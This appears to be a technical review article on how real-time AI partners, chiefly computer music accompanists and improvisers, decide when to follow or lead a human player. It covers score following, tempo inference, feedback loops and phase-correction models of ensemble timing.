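# Balancing initiative and deference in AI systems that work with people in real time

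## The decisions a real-time partner faces, and why music is used to study them

In real-time collaboration, an AI system acts at the same time as the person it works with. For example, an accompaniment program plays along with a soloist, a voice assistant listens while it talks, and a coding assistant edits a file while its owner is still typing. Such a system must repeatedly decide, often within a fraction of a second, whether to follow the person, take the lead, ask, or stay silent. Musicians and engineers have built machines that make these decisions since the late 1970s, and psychologists have measured to the millisecond how players in human ensembles time their actions as they make them. Much of the measured evidence on how two partners can divide the initiative comes from that work.

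Suppose a pianist is playing with a computer accompanist at two beats a second, and the pianist plays one beat 25 milliseconds late. The accompanist can slow down to match, hold the old tempo and let the pianist come back to it, or wait another beat or two before changing anything.

The lateness alone is not enough to decide which is right. In European chamber music, notes that players mean to sound together typically start 30 to 50 milliseconds apart, according to earlier measurements cited in *Extreme precision in rhythmic interaction is enabled by role-optimized sensorimotor coupling* (Jacoby, Polak and London, 2021). A delay of 25 milliseconds may therefore be ordinary variation, or it may be the first sign that every beat is now 5 percent longer. If every beat is longer, an accompanist that holds its tempo will be 50 milliseconds early on the second beat and 100 on the fourth, which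 is two or three times the usual gap. But if the late note was an accident and the accompanist slows down at once, it turns the accident into a tempo change, and a pianist who listens and adapts may then slow down further to stay with the machine.

Tempo changes of this size are routine. In *Human Computer Music Performance*, Dannenberg expects even "steady" popular music to vary in tempo by 5 to 10 percent over about a minute, and fairly sudden changes to be common as well. Partners also play less closely together when the tempo changes. In *Music, body, and machine*, an experiment in which people played with a robot musician, human and robot were on average about 34 milliseconds apart at a constant tempo and 53 milliseconds apart when the tempo changed.

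Initiative means acting, or changing the direction of the shared activity, without a prompt at that moment. Deference means letting the other party's action, plan or instruction override one's own. An accompanist defers when it slows down with the pianist, and takes the initiative when it slows down first because the end of a phrase is coming. It does neither when it holds its tempo, so a designer cannot treat initiative and deference as opposite ends of one scale.

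A partner leads to the extent that the others adjust to it and follows to the extent that it adjusts to them, so a player can do both in the same bar. A player's assigned role is a poor guide to how much they lead or follow. Jacoby and colleagues modelled the timing of drum trios from Mali and found that influence ran in both directions between players, whereas a theory of musical leadership would predict that it flows from one dominant person or part. *Phase correction in violin ensemble performance* similarly found that violinists corrected their timing to one another automatically, and not only because they had been assigned roles as leader and followers.

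The last distinction is between turn-based interaction, where one party waits while the other acts, and concurrent interaction, where both act and perceive at once. Engineers of speech systems call the concurrent kind full-duplex. A typed exchange with a chatbot is turn-based, so the chatbot can take ten seconds to reply without changing what the user has already written. In a duet, an accompanist has to keep playing at some tempo during the two beats it spends gathering evidence about the tempo, and the pianist hears the result and reacts to it.

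### What music offers the researcher

The advantage of studying music over other concurrent activities, such as carrying a sofa together, is that researchers can often know in advance what each person means to do. Proksch, Reeves and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination dynamics of multi-agent interaction in a musical ensemble*, describe music as an ideal model system for social interaction because it balances realism against experimental control. A written score works as a script of the interaction that experimenters can consult or alter, and ordinary conversation has nothing comparable.

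Timing errors are also easy to measure. The basic measure is asynchrony, the time between two notes meant to sound together. Jacoby and colleagues taped a sensor to each drumhead, recorded four Malian trios playing the same piece 72 times in all, and collected more than 154,000 data points. The typical asynchrony between two drummers was 17 milliseconds. Comparable figures from other traditions are 18 for Uruguayan candombe drumming, 24 for Cuban son and salsa, 29 for North Indian raga and 35 for British string quartets. Some of the difference comes from the instruments, because a drum stroke has a sharper beginning than a bowed note. Still, the figures give a designer a human range to aim at. Small errors within that range matter. *Interpersonal predictive coding in piano duets*, a review, cites studies in which network delays of roughly 10 to 40 milliseconds were enough to disturb pianists'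 timing.

Roles also change during a performance, which lets researchers separate the effect of the role from the effect of the player. Lead and accompanying drummers in Mali often trade places during hours-long celebrations, and Jacoby and colleagues had them swap after each take. The part a drummer was playing accounted for 56 percent of the variation in how steady the timing was, while which drummer had taken which part accounted for about 2 percent. On this evidence, a competent player can switch between leading and accompanying, and there is no obvious reason to build a machine that can do only one.

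A real-time partner's decisions also lack a single right answer. In *A Design Space for Live Music Agents*, Kim, Brade and colleagues (2026) ask what an agent should do when a player makes a mistake or shifts the tempo. It could absorb the deviation to keep the music coherent, or treat it as a new idea and build on it. They leave the question open, and human practice supports both responses, since improvisers often value mistakes as a place to start exploring. Standards for synchrony also vary. Jacoby and colleagues note that tight synchrony is an ideal in Malian drumming, while some looseness may be preferred in the music of Japanese Noh theatre. An evaluator therefore can't judge from the timing gap alone whether two partners should have been closer together.

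### From networked microcomputers to neural networks

The League of Automatic Music Composers, active around San Francisco Bay from 1978 to 1983, connected cheap microcomputers that each ran their own composition and sent data to the others. According to Perkis and Bischoff in *League of Automatic Music Composers 1978-1983*, no computer had an overall score or any authority over the rest, and any form the music had came from the machines' influence on one another.

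Automatic accompaniment took nearly the opposite course. Roger Dannenberg's *An On-Line Algorithm for Real-Time Accompaniment (1984)* had a computer follow a human soloist through a known piece. As Bodo outlines it in *Classical papers in Computer Music*, the program takes in the soloist's notes, matches them against the score and times the accompaniment to fit. Later systems refined the idea, including the computer-driven orchestra in Raphael's *Music Plus One and Machine Learning*, which also learns from its soloist. These systems defer by design, because the composer has already settled the notes and the machine's main task is to play them in time with the soloist.

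George Lewis began Voyager in 1985–86 as an improviser that responds to a player but also generates its own music. Lewis (1993) says explicitly in *Voyager* that the performer cannot control it.

Other improvising systems use machine learning to learn patterns from musicians' performances, then use those patterns to produce new music live. *Design Considerations for Real-Time Collaboration with Creative Artificial Intelligence* (McCormack, Hutchings and colleagues, 2020) describes these systems and adds that most kinds of improvising partners tend to suit their own designers and few others.

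Small neural networks were among the field's earlier methods, and deep ones became more common after 2012, but Kim and colleagues date the arrival of large generative models to about 2022. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio (2026)* describes two ways of making neural generators fast enough to play live. Some groups built small models that run on an ordinary processor, while others took large models meant for offline use and reduced the computation they needed until they could run in real time. Magenta RealTime, introduced in *Live Music Models (2025)*, produces a continuous stream of music that a player steers with text or audio prompts. *Streaming Generation for Music Accompaniment (2025)* deals with models that listen to a live audio stream and play along with it, which is closer to the pianist's problem. *ReaLJam (2025)* starts from the observation that each side in a jam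 session has to anticipate the other.

Greater musical range has not automatically made these systems respond faster. According to *DEMON (2026)*, Google DeepMind's Lyria RealTime, a relative of Magenta RealTime, applies control changes only at the boundaries between chunks of audio, which causes a delay of at least two seconds. The pianist playing two beats a second would play four beats in that time, and an accompaniment still at the old tempo would be 100 milliseconds out of time.

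### What 184 systems have in common

Kim and colleagues give the broadest picture of the systems people have built. They survey live music agents, which listen to musicians and make musical decisions with them during a performance, including only those that are non-deterministic, learn from data, or both.

The sample consists of 153 systems from research papers and 31 from YouTube. For the first group, the team picked 34 key papers by hand, covering 36 systems, then searched the proceedings of conferences in human-computer interaction, AI and computer music. That search yielded 731 candidates, and 117 remained after screening. For the second group, the team took the first 20 YouTube results for searches such as "AI jam session" and dropped advertisements and reviews. Six of the researchers developed a coding scheme from the material itself, with 31 dimensions and 165 codes, then went back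 over the whole collection with the finished scheme. Two people independently coded 19 of the systems and agreed about 90 percent of the time. Each of the other systems had a single coder.

The scheme has three categories for initiative. A reactive system only responds to what the user does, a proactive system mainly originates material or sets the direction, and a mixed-initiative system does some of each. The table gives the results for the dimensions most relevant to these decisions. Each percentage is a share of the systems that the team could code on that dimension, and a system could receive more than one code.

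| Dimension in Kim and colleagues | Share of systems |
|---|---|
| Initiative (180 systems) | reactive 60% (108), mixed-initiative 37% (66), proactive 3% (6) |
| Agent's role (182 systems) | accompanist 32%, mapper of gestures or other non-musical input to sound 27%, lead 26%, remixer 24%, controller 11%, interpreter 5%, conductor 3%, evaluator 1% |
| How the user steers it (181 systems) | implicitly, through playing or other main activity 65%; explicitly, through buttons, sliders and the like 48%; not at all 4% |
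| How contributions overlap in time | dense parallel 64%, sparse parallel 12%, shifting between forms 12%, no fixed rule 10%, turn-taking 5% |

Most of these musical systems wait for a person to start something, but they then play at the same time as that person, since strict turn-taking is rare. About two thirds take at least part of their direction from the playing itself. If a pianist changes key, for example, the system is supposed to detect the change and follow it. A musical agent therefore normally has to infer intent from behaviour, whereas a chatbot can usually rely on an explicit request.

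Kim and colleagues use "lead" for whoever supplies the main material, such as the melody, though a soloist who leads in this sense may still take every timing cue from the drummer. By this definition, people lead in 67 percent of the systems and accompany in 5 percent. Agents lead far more often than people accompany, so most leading agents must be sharing the lead, for instance by trading solos, or playing with people whose part is something other than accompaniment. Only 21 percent of systems let the user steer the agent's high-level behaviour during a performance, including how autonomous it is and what part it plays in the ensemble.

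The order of the first two categories in the 60–37–3 split looks safe, but the proactive figure does not. If coders disagreed about initiative as often as they disagreed overall, around 18 of the 180 labels would be open to dispute, three times the number of proactive systems. The mixed category is also defined broadly, because it includes electronic instruments that sound only when someone plays them but then produce unpredictable material. The team also adopted a definition of an agent that lists proactivity among its core traits, so a wider sample of interactive music software would probably be even more reactive.

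The larger difficulty is that the survey counts designs without measuring how well they worked, so a designer cannot infer the right amount of initiative from the most common architecture. Reactive systems may dominate because musicians prefer them, because they are easier to build, or because 80 percent of the systems with a stated purpose were for live performance, where a machine that does nothing unexpected is safer. A system that its designer demonstrated once counts the same as one that musicians have played for decades. The survey also labels each system as a whole, so an agent that starts a new idea once an hour and one that does so every few bars are both classed as mixed-initiative. An earlier survey of 23 improvising systems, by Gifford and colleagues, gives a further reason for caution. McCormack and colleagues report that it found a system's complexity had little influence on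 how much creative agency people perceived in it.

The survey is more useful for showing what designers have neglected. Among systems whose creators stressed practical technical needs, those needs included low latency (a short delay between input and response) for 85 percent, adapting to tempo changes for only 24 percent, and handling mistakes for 12 percent. After four decades, most current agents still have trouble with a pianist who slows down. Kim and colleagues say that these agents, trained mainly on clean recordings and assuming a fixed tempo, tend to collapse when a player deviates.

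### Where the analogy stops

Musicians start with a lot in common. In Dannenberg's example, "I'll solo and you come in on the bridge" is almost all the instruction players need to perform a ballad, but only because they already share conventions about how songs go and how bands organise themselves. Both partners can also use bar lines to judge when a change is likely. Someone working with a coding assistant on an unfamiliar program may have no equivalent, and the assistant has far less information for predicting what that person will do next.

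Mistakes in music also do little harm. A wrong chord is over in a second, and a good partner may even build on it. An assistant that deletes the wrong files, or a voice agent that confirms the wrong payment, does lasting damage. Surprise is also more welcome in music. Of the systems whose design values Kim and colleagues could identify, 37 percent emphasised novelty, which few people want from the software that handles their bank account.

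Results about timing and prediction are the most likely to carry over from music to other real-time work, because the constraint is much the same. *ReaLJam* names collaborative drawing and speech-to-speech conversation as tasks that raise the same problems of anticipation and synchronisation. Results about how much unprompted initiative people welcome should carry over much less well, because a bad guess in music leads only to a clumsy bar. Duets also offer very little evidence about when a partner should refuse an instruction, because pianists' requests are rarely dangerous.

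## Inferring what the person is doing and wants

How hard it is for a musical agent to infer its partner's intentions depends mostly on how much the two settled beforehand. If they share a written score, the agent already has every note the pianist means to play and only has to infer the pianist's place in the score and speed. If the pianist is improvising, the agent has to estimate the key, how busy the music is and where each phrase ends. With or without a score, the hardest thing to infer is why the pianist played something a certain way. The agent may detect exactly what happened, for example that one note came 25 milliseconds late, without being able to detect the reason.

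### Finding the place in a known score

Score following means working out in real time where a performer is in a known piece. Raphael treats it as alignment rather than recognition, because the program only has to match incoming notes to a list. But performers skip, add and misplay notes, and the program must report a position before the performer plays the rest of the phrase.

The matching algorithm that Dannenberg introduced in 1984 uses a small table. His patent on the technique, *Method and apparatus for providing coordinated accompaniment for a performance*, describes a table with a row for each note of the score and a column for each note the soloist plays. Each cell holds the largest number of notes that the program could have matched, in order, up to that point in the score and the performance. To fill a cell, the program takes the larger of the numbers to the left and above. If the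 row's note and the column's note are the same, it also adds one to the number diagonally up and to the left, and keeps the result if it is larger. The program reports a new position only when a match produces a higher number than any so far.

Suppose the score reads C D E F G and the soloist plays C D A F G, with a wrong note in the middle.

| Score | Soloist plays C | D | A (wrong) | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
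| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| E | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| F | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| G | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Position reported | C | D | none | F | G |

The A matches nothing, so the highest number stays at 2, the program reports nothing, and the accompaniment continues at its current speed. The F then raises the highest number to 3, and the program reports the fourth note of the score, treating the E as missed.

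A wrong note causes more trouble if it also occurs later in the score. If the soloist had played G in place of the A, that G would have matched the end of the score and raised the number to 3, and the accompaniment would have jumped two notes too far ahead. Dannenberg also describes a rating that subtracts one point for every score note left unmatched. Under that rule, the false G gives a rating of only 1 (three matches minus two skipped notes), which is below the 2 already reached, so the accompaniment doesn't jump. But the F that follows only brings the rating back to 2, which isn't a new maximum, so the program reports no position until the final G. The rule prevents the false jump but delays the report by one note, and later systems involve much the same trade-off between a quick report and a safe one.

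To keep up with a fast player, the program fills in only the cells near the expected position. This window of cells can move forward by at most two score notes for each note played, and it never moves back.

Each match also resets the clock that runs the accompaniment. The program sets the clock back and slows it down if the soloist is behind, and sets it forward and speeds it up if the soloist is ahead. So every late note slows the accompaniment a little, no matter why it was late.

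### From a best match to a set of probabilities

Raphael's Music Plus One works directly from sound instead of a list of detected notes, and it calculates the probability of each position in the score. It divides the audio into about 30 frames a second and represents the score as a long chain of states, with a few for the attack of each note and more for its body. At every frame, the performance either stays in its current state or moves to the next. This is a hidden Markov model because the states aren't observed directly, so the program infers them from how sudden and loud the sound is and, above all, from its pitch. The model also assumes, as is musically sensible, that notes much longer than written are fairly common and much shorter ones are rare.

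Reporting a note too early can be very damaging, because the orchestra may then reach a shared beat before the soloist does. In Raphael's phrase, this "steps on" the soloist, who has to struggle to regain control. The program therefore waits until the probability that a note has already begun passes a threshold, then estimates when it began. If the evidence points to two quite different starting times, it reports neither. Detection usually takes 30 to 90 milliseconds. Missing a note does very little harm, because the program can still predict the next orchestral note from the other notes.

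Antescofo, a system from the Paris music research institute IRCAM, estimates a musician's tempo and position in the score together. *A Coupled Duration-Focused Architecture for Real-Time Music-to-Score Alignment* (Cont, 2010) explains that the program uses its latest tempo estimate to predict how long the current note will last, then updates the tempo when it detects each new note. Another parameter sets how narrowly the program expects the next beat. The expectation narrows while notes arrive on time and widens after a note with unexpected timing, so that the tempo can respond to notes further from the expected beat. IRCAM's *Tempo inference* adds that two parameters control how closely the program's internal clock is tied to the musician.

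Cont tested the tempo tracking on a synthesised 30-note melody. After an abrupt change of tempo, the program needed several notes to settle. He then ran ten versions in which the tempo drifted smoothly. The average error in locating notes stayed between 9 and 11 milliseconds, while the average error in tempo ranged from 8 to 159 milliseconds per beat. On this evidence, locating a player in the score is much easier than estimating the player's tempo.

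Real recordings are harder to follow. On flute, clarinet and violin performances, Antescofo correctly placed an average of 91.5 percent of the notes in each file, compared with 85.7 percent for an earlier hidden Markov follower and 51 and 56 percent for two other methods. But Cont counted a note as correctly placed if the program was within 250 milliseconds of it, which is half a beat at two beats a second. Antescofo's average error in individual recordings ranged from 75 to 241 milliseconds, more than the few tens of milliseconds that usually separate human players. A follower can therefore be accurate enough to turn pages or trigger effects but not to play in time with a musician.

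Piano music is even harder to follow, because neighbouring chords share notes and the pedal blurs one into the next. In *Score Following with Hidden Tempo Using a Switching State-Space Model*, Jiang and Raphael (2020) tried to compensate with a better model of timing, which treats the tempo as an unknown that usually changes smoothly. On 50 piano excerpts, it reduced fatal errors and raised accuracy from 65.0 to 69.1 percent.

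ACCompanion, a piano accompaniment system, avoids the audio problem by taking its input from a digital keyboard, which transmits the pitch and time of every key press. *The ACCompanion* (Cancino-Chacón, Peter and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of following difficult solo pieces, most of them by Chopin. A hidden Markov model that used only the score had a median error of 646 milliseconds. A method that aligned the playing with earlier performances of the same piece had a median error of 61 milliseconds and placed 87 percent of notes within 100 milliseconds.

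The second result is probably too optimistic, because the team had only one recording of each piece and made the "earlier performances" by adding random timing errors to the recording under test. Real performances of a nocturne differ in more complex ways. Even with this help, the follower was off by an average of 1.8 seconds in the finale of Beethoven's "Waldstein" sonata. The direction of the result is still plausible, since *Simple Tempo Models for Real-Time Music Tracking* likewise concludes that passages with extremely expressive timing require knowledge of how musicians plausibly play them. For simpler music, the technique is mature enough to sell, and Antescofo's *Music AI technology* advertises software kits that use it for music education and interactive sheet music.

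### Inferring intent without a score

When there is no musical score, the designer has to choose some feature of the playing to treat as a sign of what the player wants. Improvising systems differ mainly in which feature they use.

The Continuator, a program that learns a player's style and responds in it, uses silence to infer that the player has finished a phrase. *Beyond the Cybernetic Jam Fantasy* (Pachet, 2004) describes a detector that measures the time between successive notes and sets a threshold from it. When a gap exceeds the threshold, the program treats the phrase as finished and plays a continuation. Because the threshold adapts, a pause long enough to end a fast run may not end a slow melody. The threshold is typically about 250 milliseconds, though, so the program may start playing when the player has only paused to think.

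Somax2, IRCAM's successor to the improvising program OMax, uses resemblance to follow what a musician plays. *Cocreative Interaction* describes it as listening and adapting continuously, so it doesn't have to wait for a phrase to end. The user first gives it a body of music as its memory. During a performance, whatever the musician plays activates the places in that memory where similar music occurs, and the program builds its part from those places. *Somax2 and Reinterpreting* describes these activations as peaks. As new input adds peaks, the old ones shift along the memory and decay, so recent playing counts for more than playing from half a minute ago.

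This works well enough that musicians still perform with it. IRCAM reports a duo for electric guitar and Somax2 at an Italian jazz festival in October 2025. But Somax2 can infer little from resemblance about where the player is heading. A quiet minor chord activates other quiet minor chords, whether the guitarist is ending the piece or about to start a new section. Somax2 also works on a short time scale, using only the interval between one note and the next, according to *Post-doctorat*, a project description from the French computing laboratory LaBRI. The project proposed adding longer segments so that agents could listen and play at several levels at once.

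A third approach is to ask musicians what they listen for. In *Anticipation in collaborative music performance using fuzzy systems*, Thörn, Fögel and colleagues (2019) built a controller for a virtual drummer that accompanies a jazz pianist. The pianist labelled what was happening in recordings of his own playing, and the team turned the musicians' knowledge into rules. Under one rule, the drums should become more complex if the rhythm in the lower part of the keyboard is complex.

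The rules use vague words, so the team encoded them in fuzzy logic, which lets a value belong to several categories to different degrees. On the drummer's intensity scale of 0 to 127, for example, a reading of 90 counts as 46 percent "mid-high" and 54 percent "high". Rules for both categories apply in those proportions, so the drumming changes gradually instead of switching at a boundary.

The inputs include how hard the pianist strikes the keys, how densely notes fall in the low and high registers, the state of the pedal and the time since the last note. If intensity and complexity are high and rising, the controller infers that a climax is coming and starts a drum fill. If it infers the opposite, it mutes the bass drum, then the snare when the change arrives. Of these systems, the drummer comes closest to inferring an intention, since it acts on something the pianist has not yet played.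 It can do this only for the few intentions the musicians thought to describe.

It is less clear how well the rules capture what a pianist wants. Heath (2021), in *On Human-AI Collaboration in Artistic Performance*, summarises later tests by Saffiotti and colleagues. After two concerts, the pianist called the drummer "human-like" and "surprising". In an online study, more than 90 people compared two versions of a performance by a pianist, the virtual drummer and a dancing robot. The controller set the robot's movements in one version, and the settings were random in the other. The controlled version gave a stronger sense of collaboration. However, random settings are a weak baseline, and the comparison tests how well the robot matched the music more than how well the drummer's rules captured what the pianist wanted.

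Newer systems learn their own descriptions of music, so researchers can measure how much those descriptions contain. Hawley (2026), in *Helping Music Co-Creation Agents 'Listen' Well*, trained a small neural network on four-bar windows of pop songs without any labels, froze it, and then tested what a simple linear model could predict from its output. The predictions explained 88 percent of the variation in note density, but identified the key correctly only 16 percent of the time, against 5 percent by chance. When Hawley added chord labels during training, key accuracy rose to 70 percent, although the network was never given the keys.

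Labels barely improved the network's detection of phrase boundaries. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.61 without labels and 0.62 with them. A live agent would probably do worse, because the test put the possible boundary near the middle of the window, so the network could use about two bars of music after it. Hawley treats harmony scores of this kind as a measure of what the network's output contains, and notes that small dedicated chord detectors do much better. Even so, how busy the music is seems easy to infer, while the end of a phrase remains hard to detect. Phrase endings matter more to an agent that has to judge when to come in.

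Hawley's network also cannot detect that a note is late, because it places notes on a grid of thirty-second notes (each 62 milliseconds long at two beats a second) and adjusts the grid to the tempo. That suits a songwriting assistant, but it would discard the timing evidence an accompanist needs most.

### What a late note may mean

The pianist's 25-millisecond delay may be a slip or the start of a slower tempo. It may also be expressive, if the pianist lingered on the previous note with no wish to change the speed. All three sound the same on the first late note, and they come apart on the following beats. In the cleanest case, measured against the old tempo, the pianist's next notes fall like this:

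| Reading | Lateness on three successive beats (ms) | A sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | 25, 0, 0 | keep the old beats |
| Expressive stretch | 25, 25, 25 | shift once, then keep the old beat length |
| New tempo | 25, 50, 75 | lengthen every beat |

Raphael's timing model has separate terms for the second and third readings. If *t* is the time at which a note begins, *s* the length of a beat in seconds and *l* the length of the note in beats, then

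*s*ₙ₊₁ = *s*ₙ + *σ*ₙ  
*t*ₙ₊₁ = *t*ₙ + *l*ₙ*s*ₙ + *τ*ₙ

Here *σ* is a change of tempo, which affects every later beat, and *τ* stretches or shortens a single note. A third quantity allows for error in detecting the note. The model has no separate term for a slip, but can represent it as a detection error or as a stretch that the next note cancels.

Rehearsal helps to separate a slip from an expressive choice, because a soloist tends to repeat the choice. If the violinist lingers on the same high note every time, Raphael's program learns to predict a stretch there and no longer treats the note as late. The program learns from only the last several rehearsals, since a soloist's interpretation drifts between rehearsals. At a first rehearsal it has no earlier playing to learn from, so it predicts that the tempo will stay the same.

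How much evidence should an accompanist demand before it slows down? A calculation with invented numbers gives a feel for it. Count a note as late if it comes too long after the one before, and group everything other than a new tempo under "slip". Suppose the chance that the pianist is changing tempo at this point is 0.2. Suppose also that a late note has a probability of 0.5 if the tempo has changed and 0.3 if it has not. After one late note, Bayes' rule gives

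(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.29.

A slip is still more than twice as likely as a new tempo. Now the next note is late as well. Accidents seldom happen twice running, so give a second late note a probability of 0.5 under a new tempo but only 0.05 under a slip. The result is

(0.29 × 0.5) / (0.29 × 0.5 + 0.71 × 0.05) = 0.81 (carrying the unrounded figures through).

The second note multiplies the odds of a tempo change by 10, whereas the first multiplied them by less than 2.

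Suppose the accompanist reacts fully to the first late note, by moving to the pianist's new position and lengthening its beats by 25 milliseconds. If the tempo has really changed, the two play the next beat together. If the late note was a slip, the pianist returns to the old beat and the accompanist arrives 50 milliseconds late. An accompanist that waits plays the next beat in time after a slip, but 50 milliseconds early after a change of tempo. If the chance of a tempo change is 0.29, the average gap on that beat is 35 milliseconds when the accompanist reacts at once and 15 when it waits.

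So in this example the accompanist should wait for the second note, though it will then mistime one beat if the tempo has really changed. An accompanist can also correct only a fraction of the gap, and this fraction is called the correction gain.

The answer depends heavily on the starting probability. In a dance tune where tempo changes are rare, say 0.05, two late notes raise the probability only to 0.47, and the accompanist should probably wait for a third before slowing down. Near the end of a slow movement, where a starting value of 0.5 might be reasonable, one late note raises it to 0.63 and two raise it to 0.94. Much of the skill in following a pianist may therefore be knowing where in a piece people tend to slow down.

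Imprecise timing measurements are another reason for patience. A frame in Raphael's system lasts about 33 milliseconds, so a note that is 25 milliseconds late may fall in the same frame as one that is on time.

### When the response spoils the evidence

The calculation treats the second late note as independent evidence, which is correct only if the accompanist has held its tempo. If the accompanist slows down after the first late note, a pianist who adapts to it may play the second late as well, even if the first was a slip. If this raises the probability of a second late note after a slip from 0.05 to 0.3, the probability of a real tempo change after two late notes is 0.41 instead of 0.81. A machine that doesn't account for its own influence will still calculate 0.81 and slow down further.

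Cancino-Chacón and colleagues found that when the accompaniment program ACCompanion inferred that the pianist was slowing down, rightly or not, it slowed down too. The pianist then slowed down in response, and the program slowed down again. They observe that a human accompanist would try to keep the tempo steady, and they describe the system as biased towards following. They propose that accompaniment research also model the feedback loop with the human partner, so that a system can tell when to follow and when to lead.

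The team had already tried to keep the program from reacting to every note. They compared several tempo models by how well each predicted the soloist's next note. One that took the tempo directly from the latest interval missed by an average of 4.3 seconds, and in a passage of a Chopin nocturne it even produced negative tempos. A model that corrected its tempo according to how far apart the two parts were missed by 82 milliseconds. Adding expectations from an earlier performance reduced the error to 23 milliseconds, though the "earlier performance" was again an altered copy of the one being tested. The team also warn that very accurate prediction may be a bad sign, because a model can achieve it by following the soloist too closely. The loop they describe supports this warning, since tests on recordings could not have revealed it when a recorded pianist never slows down to match the machine.

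The evidence on how this feels is informal, because it comes from three of the system's developers, two of them professionally trained pianists. One began a piece with a chord and a short pause before a run of fast notes. The program misread the pause, searched for notes that had not been played, and played at a wild tempo. The player fixed this by leaving out the chord. Another never relaxed, and spent whole performances pulling the program along and testing how much change it could handle. Because that pianist was adjusting to the program's errors, the playing was a poor guide to what the pianist wanted musically.

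The same problem can arise wherever a system acts on what it infers while the person is still working. A programmer who deletes a function may have hit the wrong key, may be tidying up, or may be starting to redesign the program. The next few edits will usually show which. If an assistant immediately rewrites the rest of the file to suit a redesign, it changes what those edits will be. If the programmer then works with the new version because undoing it is a nuisance, the assistant could easily treat that as confirmation of its guess.

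### Agreed cues

Two partners can avoid much of this guesswork by agreeing on signals. Cancino-Chacón and colleagues give the example of a chord after a long rest. Human players can't judge the timing from the soloist's playing during the rest, so they rely on a breath, a nod or a hand movement. The first note of a piece poses the same problem, and one of the three developers described playing it and hoping the program would join in at the right speed.

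A nod is strong evidence because people seldom nod in tempo by accident. To extend the invented example, suppose a nod accompanies half of all tempo changes and only one in a hundred other moments. A single nod then raises the probability of a change from 0.2 to 0.93, higher than it would be after two late notes. The nod also comes before the change, so the accompanist can adjust without playing a bad beat.

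Cues also have drawbacks. The machine needs a camera or body sensors to detect them, and the players have to agree on what they mean. A pianist playing with both hands can make few other gestures, and no one could nod for every small inflection in a nocturne. Agreed signals suit large, infrequent changes, but the machine has to infer fine changes in timing from the playing itself.

Designers already let people set some things directly and leave others for the system to infer. For the jazz pianist and the fuzzy-logic drummer, the team fixed the tempo and style before each concert and left only qualities such as intensity and complexity to inference. Somax2 can improvise with little setup, but a user can also control its responses in detail during the performance, which makes it more like an instrument.

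The machine can also send signals to the person. Cancino-Chacón and colleagues suggest showing the pianist the state of the program's tempo model, on a screen or through touch. A pianist who could tell that the program had mistaken one late note for a slower tempo could correct the program on the next beat, before both slowed down.

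## Keeping time together: how much each partner should adjust

When a pianist and a computer accompanist play a beat 40 milliseconds apart, both can adjust the timing of their next beat. If each moves 40 milliseconds towards the other, they will still be 40 milliseconds apart, but in the opposite order. How much one partner should adjust therefore depends on how much the other is adjusting. Psychologists describe this with the linear phase correction model, a short equation that they first applied mainly to people tapping a finger in time with a metronome.

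### The equation for two players

Suppose both players keep the same internal beat of length *T*. Player 1 plays beat *n* at time *x*ₙ and player 2 plays it at time *y*ₙ, so the asynchrony is *A*ₙ = *x*ₙ − *y*ₙ, which is positive when player 1 is late. With correction gains of *a*₁ and *a*₂, the players time their next notes as follows:

*x*ₙ₊₁ = *x*ₙ + *T* − *a*₁*A*ₙ + noise  
*y*ₙ₊₁ = *y*ₙ + *T* + *a*₂*A*ₙ + noise

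The signs differ because the late player has to play sooner and the early player later. Subtracting the second line from the first gives the next asynchrony:

*A*ₙ₊₁ = (1 − *a*₁ − *a*₂)*A*ₙ + noise

Only the sum of the gains matters here. Without noise, a gap of 40 milliseconds develops like this:

| Sum of gains | Multiplier | Gap on successive beats (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 40, 24, 14, 9, 5 |
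| 1 | 0 | 40, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1.6 | −0.6 | 40, −24, 14, −9, 5 |
| 2 | −1 | 40, −40, 40, −40, 40 |

The gap shrinks as long as the sum is between 0 and 2. At exactly 2, as when both players are complete followers, they overshoot forever. Above 2, each overshoot is larger than the last. At 0, nothing stops random errors from accumulating.

Real players always have some noise in their timing, so the sum also determines how far apart they typically are. Write *S* for the sum, *σ*² for the variance of the noise and *V* for the variance of the asynchrony. *V* settles where *V* = (1 − *S*)²*V* + *σ*², which gives

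*V* = *σ*² / (*S*(2 − *S*)).

The spread of the gaps (their standard deviation) is smallest when the sum *S* is 1. It is only 2 percent above that minimum when *S* is 0.8, and 25 percent above it when *S* is 0.4 or 1.6. Partners who correct too little can therefore be just as far apart as partners who correct too much, but when partners correct too much, the gaps tend to alternate, with one player early and then late.

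### Who sets the tempo

Now give the players different internal beats, *T*₁ and *T*₂. To find the tempo they settle on, multiply player 1's equation by *a*₂ and player 2's by *a*₁, then add them. The corrections cancel, and what remains is a shared beat of

(*a*₂*T*₁ + *a*₁*T*₂) / (*a*₁ + *a*₂).

Each player's share of the lead is therefore the other player's gain divided by the sum of the two gains. The players also keep a constant gap of (*T*₁ − *T*₂) / (*a*₁ + *a*₂), because each player departs from their preferred tempo only while there is a gap to correct.

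Suppose a human prefers beats 500 milliseconds apart and corrects a quarter of any timing gap (a gain of 0.25), while a machine is set to 520 milliseconds and corrects three quarters (a gain of 0.75). Because the machine makes three quarters of the correction, the human has three quarters of the lead. They settle at 0.75 × 500 + 0.25 × 520 = 505 milliseconds, with the human 20 milliseconds ahead. On every beat, the human waits 5 milliseconds longer than they prefer, and the machine plays 15 milliseconds sooner than its setting.

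If both gains were a fifth as large, at 0.05 and 0.15, the tempo would still be 505 milliseconds, but the human would be 100 milliseconds ahead. The ratio of the gains determines who leads, and their sum determines how closely the two play together.

However, a designer controls only the machine's gain, so giving the machine more of the lead loosens the timing between the partners. If the human's gain stays at 0.25, the machine has to cut its own gain to about 0.08 to take three quarters of the lead. The two gains then sum to only 0.33, and the same difference in preferred tempo produces a gap of 60 milliseconds. A machine can lead and still play closely with a person only if the person corrects more strongly in response.

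### What professional quartets do

In a quartet, each player can correct towards three others. If all the gains equal *a*, the same subtraction gives a multiplier of 1 − 4*a* for any pair of players, so the best gain is 0.25. Wing, Endo and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal feedback correction in string quartet synchronization*, proved that if all gains are equal, the best gain in a group of any size is one divided by the number of players. In their simulations of a quartet with unequal gains, the best average gain was still about 0.25.

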